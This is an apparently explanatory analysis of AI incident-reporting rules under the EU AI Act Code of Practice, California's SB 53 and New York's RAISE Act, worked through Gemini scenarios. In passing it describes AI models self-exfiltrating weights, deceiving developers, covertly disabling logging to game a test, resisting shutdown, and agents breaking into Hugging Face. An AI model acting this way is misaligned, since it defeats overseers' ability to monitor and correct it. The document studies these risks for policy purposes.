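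The five-day deadline may cover events that the Act does not define as serious incidents. A model's weights are the learned numbers that make it work, and anyone who has them can run the model without Google's safeguards. Samwald and colleagues include both theft by an intruder and a model copying itself out of secure storage. But neither is among the harms in Article 3(49), and under the Code's glossary the Act's definitions prevail over any competing interpretation. If a thief had copied Gemini's weights and not yet used them, Google could argue that no serious incident had occurred. The AI Office could reply that the theft was serious harm to property, or that Google had accepted the five-day deadline by signing. Whichever argument is better in law, Google would be unwise not to report the theft, because the AI Office assesses signatories by how well they follow the Code.

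Researchers don't always group thefts with other incidents. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), a study based on nine safety-critical industries, covers incidents that affect safety and rights but not those in which outsiders compromise an AI system, though it notes that the two can be related. The water plant case suggests why the Code groups them. A stolen copy of Gemini could be used to carry out the same attack, and Google couldn't stop it by closing an account.

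After the initial report, the company must send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident. It must then send a final report covering all nine items within 60 days. An incident counts as resolved when the company has taken measures to repair the harm, where possible, and to assess and reduce the related systemic risks. The company decides for itself, at least at first, whether it has done this. The Code sets no limit on how long resolution may take, so a difficult case could require updates for years.

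If several similar incidents occur within the reporting period, the company may cover them in the report on the first, as long as it meets the deadlines for the first. It must keep its records for at least five years from the date of the document or the incident, whichever is later.

### The Commission's template

The Commission published a form for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to the regulation tracker Digital Policy Alert in *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents* (2025). The form's fields follow Commitment 9, and providers can use it to show that they have complied with Article 55(1)(c). The Commission said it wanted to make reporting consistent and transparent, according to the news service MLex in *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models* (2025).

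*Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm act legal, points out that the template has no field for whether a report is initial, intermediate or final. Google could easily state this in the text, but without the field, an office handling dozens of incidents would have more trouble sorting the reports.

This template is separate from the one for high-risk systems, which the European Commission released in draft with its guidance on Article 73 and opened for comment until 7 November 2025. The two templates have similar names and appeared within weeks of each other. Google would use the template for general-purpose models, and the company in Lyon would use the one for high-risk systems.

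### What signing the Code changes

The European Commission states in its questions and answers that the Code "does not impose obligations" and only helps companies to meet those in the Act. Act legal, less accurately, describes Commitment 9 as a set of binding obligations that signatories accept, while also calling the Code voluntary. The difference would matter if Google missed one of the Code's deadlines. The Code can't itself be the basis for a fine, so the Commission would have to show that Google had broken the Act by delaying unduly. Missing a deadline it had agreed to would be strong evidence of that, but Google could still try to justify the delay.

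Signing the Code gives a company an accepted way to show that it complies with the Act. Article 55(2) allows providers to rely on a code of practice until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, a technical standard that would carry a legal presumption of compliance. The European Commission confirms in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that it and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have found the Code adequate for this purpose. The Commission says it will focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they adhere to the Code. However, adherence does not conclusively prove compliance with the Act.

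Meta is not on the Commission's list of signatories and has not agreed to any specific reporting deadline. If one of its models carries systemic risk, Meta would have to show its compliance another way.

Under the Code, a signatory's report is not an admission of wrongdoing, and the Act's confidentiality rules protect the information in it. Act legal compares this to the EU's data protection law, under which reporting a breach does not automatically lead to a penalty, but doubts whether the principle will hold in practice. That doubt is reasonable, because an honest root cause analysis may well describe a failure to assess or mitigate a risk, and Article 55 requires providers to do both.

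### Fines and enforcement since August 2026

Under Article 101, if the Commission finds that a provider acted intentionally or negligently, it can fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. If the Commission counts Alphabet's turnover, which is more than $500 million a day, the maximum fine for Google is above $5 billion.

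Failing to report an incident would infringe the Act, which is a ground for a fine under Article 101. Other grounds include ignoring a request for documents, giving incorrect or misleading information, and refusing access to a model. If the AI Office read about the water plant in the newspapers and asked Google for its records, an evasive answer could lead to a fine even if the incident turned out not to be reportable.

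These powers have applied since 2 August 2026, and the Omnibus did not delay them, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini confirmed in *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The Commission can fine a provider, require it to reduce a risk and, in serious cases, ask it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Omnibus amended parts of Article 3 but not its definition of a serious incident.

Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into line with the Act. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google released in the first half of 2025, seems to be one of these, so Google may not yet be legally obliged to report an incident that involves only that model. This grace period does not cover Gemini 3 or Gemini 4, which came later.

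For the first year, the Commission promised not to reproach signatories that had not yet implemented every commitment. That leniency has ended, but according to *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues", in which its staff discuss a company's practices with the company. It may use its formal powers if the dialogues are not enough.

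The Commission did not name any provider as the target of a formal step in that explanation or in the parts of its 3 August 2026 announcement that describe the start of enforcement. Incident reports are confidential, so companies may have filed some even though none have been published. Outsiders can't tell whether Google has had nothing to report, has reported and received a satisfactory response, or has failed to report.

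Companies that build products on general-purpose models provide one outside check, because they can complain to the European Commission that a model's provider has broken its duties, including the duty to report serious incidents. The Lyon company could complain if it believed that Google had not reported the sepsis case, but it would have to be willing to antagonise its supplier and draw attention to its own product's part in a death.

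### Criticisms of the threshold

Latham & Watkins, in *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* (2025), wrote that the Code does not settle the criteria for reporting serious incidents and gives providers some leeway. The rota and sepsis cases illustrate the difficulty. A company needs only a reasonable suspicion to report and admits nothing by reporting, so when the facts are uncertain it can report and let the AI Office judge. This helps less when the facts are clear and the dispute is about how indirect a cause may be. Worked examples would help more, and the Commission's draft guidance on the same definition includes some, but only for high-risk systems.

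The Frontier Model Forum warns that an authority could receive too many reports and miss the serious ones. Telling companies to report doubtful cases increases that risk, especially since Gemini has a vast number of users, the rights category has no severity threshold, and "indirectly" could cover many events. The Code lets companies combine similar incidents and write shorter reports on less severe ones, which reduces the work per incident but not the number of incidents that qualify. Still, over-reporting is easier to correct than under-reporting, because the AI Office can narrow its guidance if it receives trivial reports but cannot see the reports that companies decide not to send.

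The deadlines could also give a company an incentive not to look for incidents, because they start only when it becomes aware of its model's involvement. Measure 9.1 reduces this incentive by requiring signatories to search outside sources, and the Commission can fine companies for negligent as well as intentional breaches. A company that failed to notice a widely reported attack involving its model would have a poor defence. But no deadline would help with a death in a hospital that never told Google which software it used.

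The clearest gap is near misses, which the Code by Samwald and colleagues does not require Google to report separately. If Google prevented an attack on a water plant by closing the criminal's account an hour beforehand, it would have no incident to report.

Elsewhere, the Code requires signatories to consider near misses when they identify a model's risks. After a near miss, a signatory may also have to reassess its safety framework or update its Model Report, in which it explains to the AI Office why a model's risks are acceptable. Google must give the AI Office an updated Model Report within five business days of confirming it.

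For its most capable models on the market, Google must also provide an updated report at least every six months, with some exceptions. Outside that schedule, Google must update the report after a near miss only if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the near miss has materially undermined the case for accepting the model's risk. It then has a "reasonable amount of time" to complete the update. A single foiled attack might not meet that test, since Google could say that its safeguards had worked. That argument would be harder to make after ten foiled attacks, but none of them would start a deadline of 2, 5, 10 or 15 days.

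## What California's SB 53 requires to be reported

Neither the EU nor California sets a deadline for reporting a foiled attack on a water plant. SB 53 also excludes many events in which people are hurt. If a product built on Gemini contributed to one patient's death, Google would probably have to tell the AI Office but not Cal OES. California goes further than the EU in one respect, because a model deceiving its developer can be a reportable incident even if nobody is harmed.

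### The four categories

The California Legislature defined a "critical safety incident" as any one of these events:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, modifies them or copies them out, and this "results in death or bodily injury".
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

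Only deception counts without any harm.

Google must report a theft of model weights if it leads to even one injury, however minor. If a foreign intelligence service copied Gemini's weights and nobody got hurt, Google would not have to tell California, whereas the EU's Code of Practice gives it five days to report the theft. If the theft led to an injury a year later, Google would have to report it to California then, but it might never find out, because it can't monitor a copy of Gemini running on somebody else's computers.

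The act does not define "loss of control." The term clearly covers a model that copies itself to an outside server and resists attempts to shut it down. It may or may not cover an agent that malfunctions and keeps sending wrong commands to a hospital's drug pumps after staff have tried to stop it. In both cases, the incident meets this test only if somebody is hurt. A model that escaped and wiped the records of a thousand companies without hurting anyone would not meet it, though Google might have to report the incident as a catastrophe if the damage exceeded $1 billion.

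The rule on deception applies only when a model deceives its developer, so lying to a customer doesn't count. It excludes deception during tests, but only tests designed to elicit this behaviour. If Google set Gemini a programming test and the model secretly disabled the logging software to get a better score, the exclusion would not apply. Google would then have to judge whether the episode showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The act sets no baseline for that comparison and does not specify what evidence would demonstrate an increase, so the developer has a lot of room to decide that an episode was minor.

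### What counts as a catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will "materially contribute" to one of two outcomes. Either more than 50 people die or suffer serious injury, or property worth more than $1 billion is damaged or lost. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of these things:

- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
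- With no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

Under the act, a catastrophe must result from a single incident. If sixty people died after Gemini encouraged them to harm themselves in separate conversations, their deaths would probably not qualify.

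Whether Google would have to report the attack on the water plant could depend on how closely the criminal supervised Gemini. Suppose the poisoned supply kills sixty people, which is enough to meet the act's threshold for deaths. The cyberattack provision would apply if the criminal gave Gemini the goal and left it to work unsupervised. It would not apply if the criminal used Gemini to plan the attack and approved each step, because a human was supervising. Google might still have to report the supervised attack if poisoning a reservoir counts as releasing a chemical weapon, but the act doesn't define that term.

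The law also excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. This exclusion would cover a poison recipe copied from a textbook, but arguably not one that Gemini pieced together from scattered papers. It would not apply merely because a rival's chatbot gives the same answer. The law also excludes risks from lawful activity of the federal government, and from harm caused by a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute. A fall in the value of a company's shares does not count towards the $1 billion threshold.

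SB 53 is less clear about how much harm must actually happen. If an attack could have killed thousands but killed three, the most natural reading is that Google would have nothing to report in this category, because a risk of more than 50 casualties materializes only when there are more than 50 casualties. A regulator could reply that the category requires only "harm", with no number attached, and that the three deaths resulted from a catastrophic risk. The definition of catastrophic risk also includes the word "foreseeable", so a disaster of a kind that nobody could have foreseen might fall outside it, however many people it killed.

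### Fifteen days, or twenty-four hours

A developer must report a critical safety incident to Cal OES within 15 days of "discovering" it. If Google learns on 1 March that someone has stolen Gemini's weights, and on 20 March that the thief has used them to injure a person, the report is due by 4 April. The 15 days run from 20 March because the theft becomes a critical safety incident only with the injury.

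The act does not specify how sure a developer must be before an incident counts as discovered. Under the EU Code a reasonable suspicion is enough, but a company in California could argue that it had not discovered an incident until its investigators confirmed the cause. The legislature weakened that argument by stating in its findings that the purpose of reporting is to inform public authorities promptly.

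When an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency. That authority need not be Cal OES. After alerting that authority, the developer must still report to Cal OES within 15 days, according to *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis for a hearing on 11 September.

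The faster deadline has a gap because it applies only to critical safety incidents, and every category of incident except deception requires harm to have happened. The committee's staff gave the example of a developer that detects that its model has helped to develop a bioweapon. But if nobody has released the weapon, there has been no harm, and the event doesn't seem to fit any category. Google would surely call the police anyway, but SB 53 might not require it to.

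The act also requires the developer to make this disclosure "as required by law", which probably means that the developer must follow other laws when choosing whom to tell and what to hand over. A developer could argue that it must disclose only where another law already requires it, but on that reading the 24-hour rule would add little.

### What Google would have to send

A Californian report has four items:

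- the date of the incident
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident
- a "short and plain statement" describing it
- whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model

The report SB 53 requires could fit on one page. The EU Code also requires a root cause analysis and regular updates, whereas a California developer that learns more may file an amended report but doesn't have to. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) criticizes state laws for requiring reports without specifying what investigation must follow or what evidence developers must keep. Google could meet the deadline with a bare description and never tell Cal OES why its safeguards had failed.

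Because the form is short, a developer can give a date and a plain description long before it has finished investigating, and can amend them afterwards. This answers one objection from the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, which complained that a developer may not know all the facts within 15 days and asked for more flexibility.

Developers and members of the public can both submit reports through a secure online portal, according to Cal OES's web page on the law, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. A member of the public could therefore report an incident involving Gemini before Google does. Cal OES must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public.

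Cal OES and the attorney general may pass reports on to the governor, the legislature, state agencies or the federal government, after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must also send the legislature and the governor a yearly report with anonymized, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. Anonymity will be hard to preserve, because the San Francisco Public Press' *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (2025) lists only five companies that the law would regulate: Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI. Even the type of incident could identify a company, so Cal OES may have to keep the yearly report vague.

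Google might one day be able to follow a federal incident-reporting standard instead of California's. Cal OES may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer could then declare that it would follow the designated federal standard, even if that standard did not require any report to California. Breaking the federal standard after making that declaration would also violate SB 53.

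### Summaries of risk from internal use

Large developers must use the same portal to send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, whether or not an incident has occurred. They must send these every three months unless they give Cal OES their own "reasonable schedule" in writing. The act doesn't specify what a summary must contain or who decides whether a schedule is reasonable.

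Suppose Google's engineers let an unreleased Gemini model write security software, and a risk assessment finds that the model could evade their monitoring. Google would have to send Cal OES a summary of that assessment even if the model had never tried to evade anything. If the model did try, the attempt might be reportable as deception, and Google would have to mention the internal use in the incident report. The summaries could give Cal OES an early view of dangers that the incident categories don't cover. But this provision applies only to assessments that a developer has made, and does not itself require one after a worrying event.

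Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, originally wanted developers to publish these assessments. By September 2025 the legislature had changed the bill to require confidential summaries instead. The same three business groups still called the quarterly schedule unnecessary and warned that criminals or foreign adversaries might obtain the information. Cal OES must restrict access to staff with a specific need to know.

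### The penalty for not reporting

A large developer that fails to report an incident faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. The same cap applies if the developer fails to submit a required summary or makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless it made the statement reasonably and in good faith. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty.

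California's penalty of up to $1 million equals less than three minutes of Alphabet's revenue. The EU's maximum fine for Google, above $5 billion, is thousands of times higher. California's penalty is for breaking the act's rules, including the duty to report, not for causing deaths, so the San Francisco Public Press misdescribed it when it calculated a penalty of $20,000 per life for an event with 50 victims. Families could still sue Google under other laws, because the act leaves duties under those laws in place.

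A small penalty can still matter to a company that cares about its reputation, since the attorney general would have to sue to collect it. Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute told the newspaper that tech companies are very transactional and that even a low fine sends a message. That seems right for a failure that is likely to be discovered, but it is less convincing for a hidden one, where a company would weigh a small chance of paying a modest fine against the embarrassment of reporting.

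### Two definitions in one act

SB 53 defines "critical safety incident" twice, and the definitions differ. The reporting duty uses the definition in the Business and Professions Code. The whistleblower protections use the one in the Labor Code, which covers all foundation models, including those trained with too little computing power to count as frontier models. The Labor Code definition also includes theft of model weights that results in "damage to, or loss of, property", with no minimum amount.

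If a thief copied the weights of an older, smaller Gemini model and used them to steal $20 million from a bank, this would be a critical safety incident under the whistleblower chapter. Google would not have to report it, because the model is below the computing threshold and because nobody was injured.

The wider definition helps determine which employees the chapter protects, namely those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, but it does not widen what they can safely disclose. The chapter protects a disclosure only if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken the act's rules on transparency and reporting. An engineer who guards the older model's weights could therefore be a covered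 employee but have no protection under this chapter for telling the attorney general about the bank theft. California's general whistleblower law might still protect her.

The mismatch seems to be left over from drafting. Earlier in 2025, the reporting duty also covered all foundation models, and the drafters probably narrowed one definition without fully updating the other.

### How the definition shrank in 2025

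In 2024 Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener that was stricter than SB 53, and commissioned experts to advise on what to do instead. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended combining mandatory incident reports from developers with voluntary reports from users. In July 2025 Wiener added such a system to SB 53, with reports going to the attorney general. His press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, gave weapons threats enabled by a model, major cyberattacks and loss of control as examples of what companies would report.

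The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 53* (2025), written for a hearing on 16 July, gives an earlier definition that was much wider than the one that became law.

| | Bill as amended on 8 July 2025 | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Weight theft | Reportable without any harm | Must result in death or bodily injury |
| People killed or seriously injured in a catastrophe | More than 100 | More than 50 |
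| Cyberattacks that can be catastrophic | Those a model conducts or assists | Those a model conducts with no meaningful human oversight |
| Loss of control | Must cause death, injury or damage to rights in money or property | Must cause death or bodily injury |
| Deception of the developer | Reportable outside a test designed to elicit it | Must also show materially increased catastrophic risk |
| Recipient | Attorney General | Cal OES |

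The lower casualty figure is the only change in the table that widened the definition. It seems to have had little technical basis. Erik Mebust, Wiener's communications director, told the San Francisco Public Press, "We had to pick a number."

In its July analysis, the Assembly committee contrasted the bill's 15-day deadline with the 72 hours in New York's bill, and questioned whether the attorney general was the right authority to respond to an imminent threat. At the July hearing, Wiener agreed to add the 24-hour rule. The later move from the attorney general to Cal OES, an emergency agency, fits the committee's concern, although the September analysis doesn't give a reason for the change.

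In July Wiener also agreed to a fifth category, which was gone from the bill by September. It would have required a developer to report the first time a model reached one of the developer's own danger thresholds. The committee's staff argued for disclosing thresholds, citing among other examples Google's statement that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed its early warning threshold for cyberattacks. Under the fifth category, Google would probably have had to report as an incident the first time a Gemini model reached a Critical Capability Level, even in a laboratory test. The category would also have given companies a reason to set their thresholds high, since they would have chosen what triggered a report.

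The final law also omits a requirement from the July bill that could have obliged Google to publish some of the details missing from its Frontier Safety Framework. The bill would have required a developer's published safety protocol to describe in specific detail whom it would notify after a critical safety incident and on what timeline. The final law requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" identifying and responding to such incidents.

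### Why the thresholds are so high

Committee staff wrote in the Assembly committee's September analysis that the legislature had limited some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm", among other changes, to address opponents' concerns. The San Francisco Public Press traced the new condition on weight theft to amendments of 5 September, a week before the Assembly passed the bill. Mebust said the changes came out of discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. Wiener's office couldn't tell the newspaper who had made the individual edits. Google took no public position on the bill.

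The governor's experts had also advised lawmakers to concentrate on marginal risk, meaning the danger that AI models add to that from older technologies such as search engines. In July the committee's staff cited this advice to explain the bill's focus on catastrophe, and acknowledged that the high threshold would capture "only the most dire situations". At a hearing on 11 September Wiener described the final bill as "very light touch". Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) treats SB 53 as the version that was politically acceptable in California after the rejection of SB 1047's stronger provisions.

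The argument about marginal risk supports focusing on severe dangers, but it doesn't explain why reporting should wait until someone is injured. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, pointed out that whoever fully controls a stolen model can train its safeguards away. Tsalidis called the theft of weights a "huge, huge red flag". The Frontier Model Forum's concern about overwhelming the authorities with reports is a weak objection to reporting thefts, because a handful of companies are unlikely to lose their weights often. The concern better justifies the limit on reporting deception, since a model in constant internal use might mislead its developer in small ways many times a day.

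The harm requirements are also a poor fit for the law's purpose. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for future policy, and the experts' report had listed near misses among the things that reporting systems in other fields reveal. Under the final definition, California learns about many dangers only after someone has been hurt. Officials found that even the break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, did not meet the threshold (GovAI, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*). In November 2026, the state recommended expanding incident reporting (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

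## New York's 72-hour deadline

The RAISE Act uses California's four categories of critical safety incident almost word for word, so Google will rarely have to report an event in New York that it does not have to report in California. The main difference is that, from 1 January 2027, a developer will have 72 hours to report an incident to the DFS office, compared with 15 days in California. It will also have less scope to dispute when that period began.

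On 27 March 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendments that created this version, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*. The amendments replaced the entire act she had signed three months earlier.

### Two starting points

In the amended text published by the New York State Senate, the 72 hours start when the developer determines that there has been a critical safety incident or when it learns facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that there has been one.

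Suppose someone steals the weights of a Gemini model and uses the copy to attack a water plant. At 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027, Google's security staff establish that the attacker used the stolen copy. They already know from the news that several people are in hospital with poisoning. Google's lawyers open a review, and on Friday 12 March a committee concludes that this was a critical safety incident.

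Google had the facts for a reasonable belief on 1 March, so it must report by 9 a.m. on Thursday 4 March, eight days before its own review ends. If only the committee's determination counted, the report would be due on Monday 15 March. In California the 15 days run from "discovering" the incident, so the report is probably due by 16 March. But Google could argue that it discovered the incident only when the committee reached its conclusion, which would give it until 27 March.

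That argument is much weaker in New York, because the period depends on what the company knows, not on what it has concluded. Google could not gain time by postponing the committee's meeting. It might still argue that it can use the later of the two starting points, since the act joins them with "or" and doesn't specify that the earlier one applies. A court would probably reject that reading. A company usually has grounds for a belief before it makes a formal determination, so the reasonable-belief test would hardly ever matter if the company could choose the later date.

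The act does not specify how senior an employee must be for their knowledge to count as the company's. If one analyst's knowledge is enough, the 72 hours could run out over a weekend before anyone who knows the law reads the analyst's message. Davis Wright Tremaine advises developers to make sure that their internal procedures allow staff to distinguish a technical bug from a critical safety incident in time to meet the deadline.

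The report should not take long to write. It has the same four items as California's, and later amendments are again optional. In the stolen-weights case, Google could file the report without knowing how the thief got in. Deception by a model would be harder to report in time. Researchers might need weeks to decide whether an episode showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and they could disagree about when the evidence became strong enough for a reasonable belief.

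### The 24-hour rule

New York also copied California's 24-hour deadline for warning an appropriate authority about an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. If Google realized that Monday morning that the thief was about to attack a second plant, it would have until Tuesday morning to alert the police or a public safety agency. The safest reading is that Google would still have to send the DFS office a report by Thursday.

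The drafters changed when the 72-hour deadline starts, but the 24-hour deadline still starts when the developer "discovers" the danger. Google could therefore argue that it did not have to warn the police until it had confirmed the threat, even though the 72-hour deadline was already running. The mismatch looks like an oversight, and a company would be reckless to rely on it. The rule also has the same gap as California's for most dangers that have not yet hurt anybody.

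### The office and its power to make rules

The DFS office is now called the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). Hochul announced its first full-time hire only in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). A Chinese-language news report, *紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查* (張, 2026), identifies him as Marc Gilman, the office's deputy director and former chief lawyer of the company Theta Lake.

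The Frontier Model Forum worries that an office may be unable to assess the reports it receives, and that concern clearly applies to New York. The state plans to rely partly on outside experts. In November Hochul announced a research centre at Binghamton University which, according to 張, will evaluate advanced AI systems independently and help the office review companies' safety frameworks. The centre is meant to bring together more than 80 researchers from across the state. They could help the office understand a report about a deceptive model, though perhaps not within days of receiving it.

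Unlike Cal OES, the office may adopt whatever rules it needs to implement the act, and it may consider further reporting requirements if they would serve safety and transparency. The act's examples include "post-critical safety incident information", plans and protocols for sharing, and sending safety frameworks to the office. The office could therefore require a root cause analysis after an incident, as the EU's Code of Practice does, without new legislation.

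It is less clear whether the office could also demand reports of near misses. It can't change the definition of a critical safety incident, which is in the statute, so the 72-hour rule still won't cover a stolen model that has hurt nobody. The office could try to create a separate report for such events, but a developer might challenge this as an attempt to restore what the legislature had removed. Spangler reported that Hochul has also said the state could require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch". A rule requiring safeguards would have weaker legal support, because the examples in the rulemaking clause are all about information.

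The steps New York announced in autumn 2026 mainly concerned registration. The office opened an online portal for large developers on 10 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*. The Department of Financial Services has also published an information page for developers. Bot Mutiny, a blog critical of the industry, quotes the department in *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) as saying that the public will be able to report incidents once the law takes effect.

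An engineer who believed Google had missed the deadline could use that public channel, but the RAISE Act would not protect them. SB 53 does protect whistleblowers, a difference the law firm Morrison Foerster points out in *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

The office must consider sending incident reports to the state's attorney general, and it may also pass them to other government bodies. The act does not limit these to bodies in New York. Narayan (2026) argues in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that states could exchange confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. Cal OES might then learn of an incident through New York well before California's own deadline. The office will publish anonymized, aggregated summaries of incidents each year from 2028, a year after California's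 begin.

### Named contacts and a more detailed framework

A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the office's costs. The statement must name a main contact and two substitutes to receive questions about the act from the office or other authorities. Google must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information materially changes or the model changes owner.

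Requiring named contacts is a practical improvement, because Google's framework names nobody whom a government could call after an incident. The public won't see the names, because the office must leave contact details out of its published list of developers. The contacts only have to answer for Google when the office asks, and they don't have to be the people who decide whether an event is reportable.

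New York also requires more than California in the safety framework that a large developer must publish. The RAISE Act requires the developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each listed topic, whereas SB 53 requires a description of how it "approaches" each one. Morrison Foerster describes the two states' requirements as identical despite this difference in wording. The lists of topics do match, and both include identifying and responding to critical safety incidents. Version 3.1 of the Frontier Safety Framework mentions incidents four times in passing, which would be hard to defend as a detailed description. If Google intends to comply through that document, it will probably have to add to it.

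### Penalties

Under the act, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, depending on severity. The $1 million is a maximum, though Davis Wright Tremaine writes of fines "starting at" that amount. Only large developers face these penalties, which apply to failing to report an incident, failing to publish or send a required document, making a false statement about catastrophic risk, and breaking their own framework. Individuals cannot sue under the act.

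Even $3 million is little to a company of Alphabet's size, but the higher maximum for later violations might still matter, because one badly handled incident could involve several violations. For example, Google might miss the deadline and then mislead the public about the risk. The act doesn't specify whether the second violation would count as a later one if both came before a court together.

After a hearing, the office itself can impose a penalty of $1,000 a day for a missing or false disclosure statement. Alphabet's revenue exceeds $1,000 a second, so the ban on operating without a statement is the more serious threat.

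On 17 November 2026, the attorney general, Letitia James, announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act and other AI safety laws. EconoTimes reported that she had chosen Cristy Phillips to lead it and was still hiring staff.

### What dropped out of the 2025 version

The legislature passed a much broader bill in June 2025. According to the law firm Davis Polk, Hochul signed it that December on condition that the legislature pass agreed amendments bringing it closer to California's law.

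The earlier version required large developers to report "safety incidents". A summary on the legal website JD Supra describes these as known or suspected occurrences of critical harm, meaning harm on a very large scale, or of an increased risk of it. An incident could therefore be reportable even if nobody was hurt. The later version kept the 72-hour deadline and the reasonable-belief test but dropped most of what they had applied to.

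| | Passed in June 2025 | As amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Theft or release of model weights | Reportable if it increased the risk of critical harm | Must result in death or bodily injury |
| Failure of controls | Reportable if it increased the risk of critical harm | Loss of control must cause death or bodily injury |
| Unauthorized use of a model | Reportable if it increased the risk of critical harm | No category of its own |
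| Who must report | Large developers | All frontier developers |
| Recipient | Attorney general and the state's homeland security and emergency services division | DFS office |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Under the 2025 version, Google would probably have had to report the theft of the weights within 72 hours, while the authorities still had a chance to prevent the attack. The amended version doesn't require Google to report anything until somebody is injured. A foiled attack on the water plant might also have counted as unauthorized use under the 2025 version, if it had exposed a weakness in Gemini's safeguards that other criminals could exploit.

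In her signing memorandum, quoted by Davis Wright Tremaine, Hochul objected that the original bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She had a point, because "increased risk" is vague and a company with 72 hours to decide needs a definition that its staff can apply. But vagueness doesn't explain why the theft of a model's weights should count only after an injury, since theft is a specific event. The amended act also keeps a vague test in the category for deception, where vagueness arguably does the most damage.

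A better argument for the change is that developers can now apply one definition in both states. If New York had kept its own definition, Google's staff would have had to judge the same event by two standards in the first three days, when they knew least about it. The drawback is that New York, like California before it, gave up the early warnings.

張 writes, without giving a source, that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta lobbied against the act for a year, then came out in support of it a month after Hochul signed it. According to the same article, OpenAI and Anthropic told *The New York Times* that similar laws in two large states were good for policy overall.

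### Reporting under a federal standard instead

New York copied California's clause letting a developer follow a designated federal law, regulation or guidance document instead of the state's own reporting rules. The federal standard must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk, and its reporting requirements must be substantially equivalent to New York's or stricter. If Google declared that it would follow such a standard, meeting it would satisfy both the 72-hour and the 24-hour rules until Google withdrew its declaration or the office revoked the designation.

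Unlike California's clause, New York's requires a developer that chooses the federal route to send the DFS office a copy of each incident report at the same time as it reports to the federal authorities.

Each state compares the federal standard with its own rules, so a federal deadline of 15 days could meet California's standard but not New York's. The clause also covers federal guidance documents, which are often voluntary, but a developer that chose to follow one under this clause could face a state penalty for departing from it.

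Congress has not passed a suitable law. 張 reports that as of 4 November 2026 it had passed no act setting general rules for private AI systems. A bill introduced in the House of Representatives in June would make frontier developers report their models' dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). That duty alone would not qualify, because reports of capabilities would not replace incident reports. Another proposal, the FRONTIER Act, was still a bill in late July, according to Restrepo's *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (2026). A federal agency could issue suitable guidance without waiting for Congress, but a state would still have to designate it.

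### Illinois and federal preemption

Illinois's frontier AI law, SB 315, starts in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). Google will then have a third state's law to follow. If its incident rules differ from those of California and New York, the definition those two states share will be less useful.

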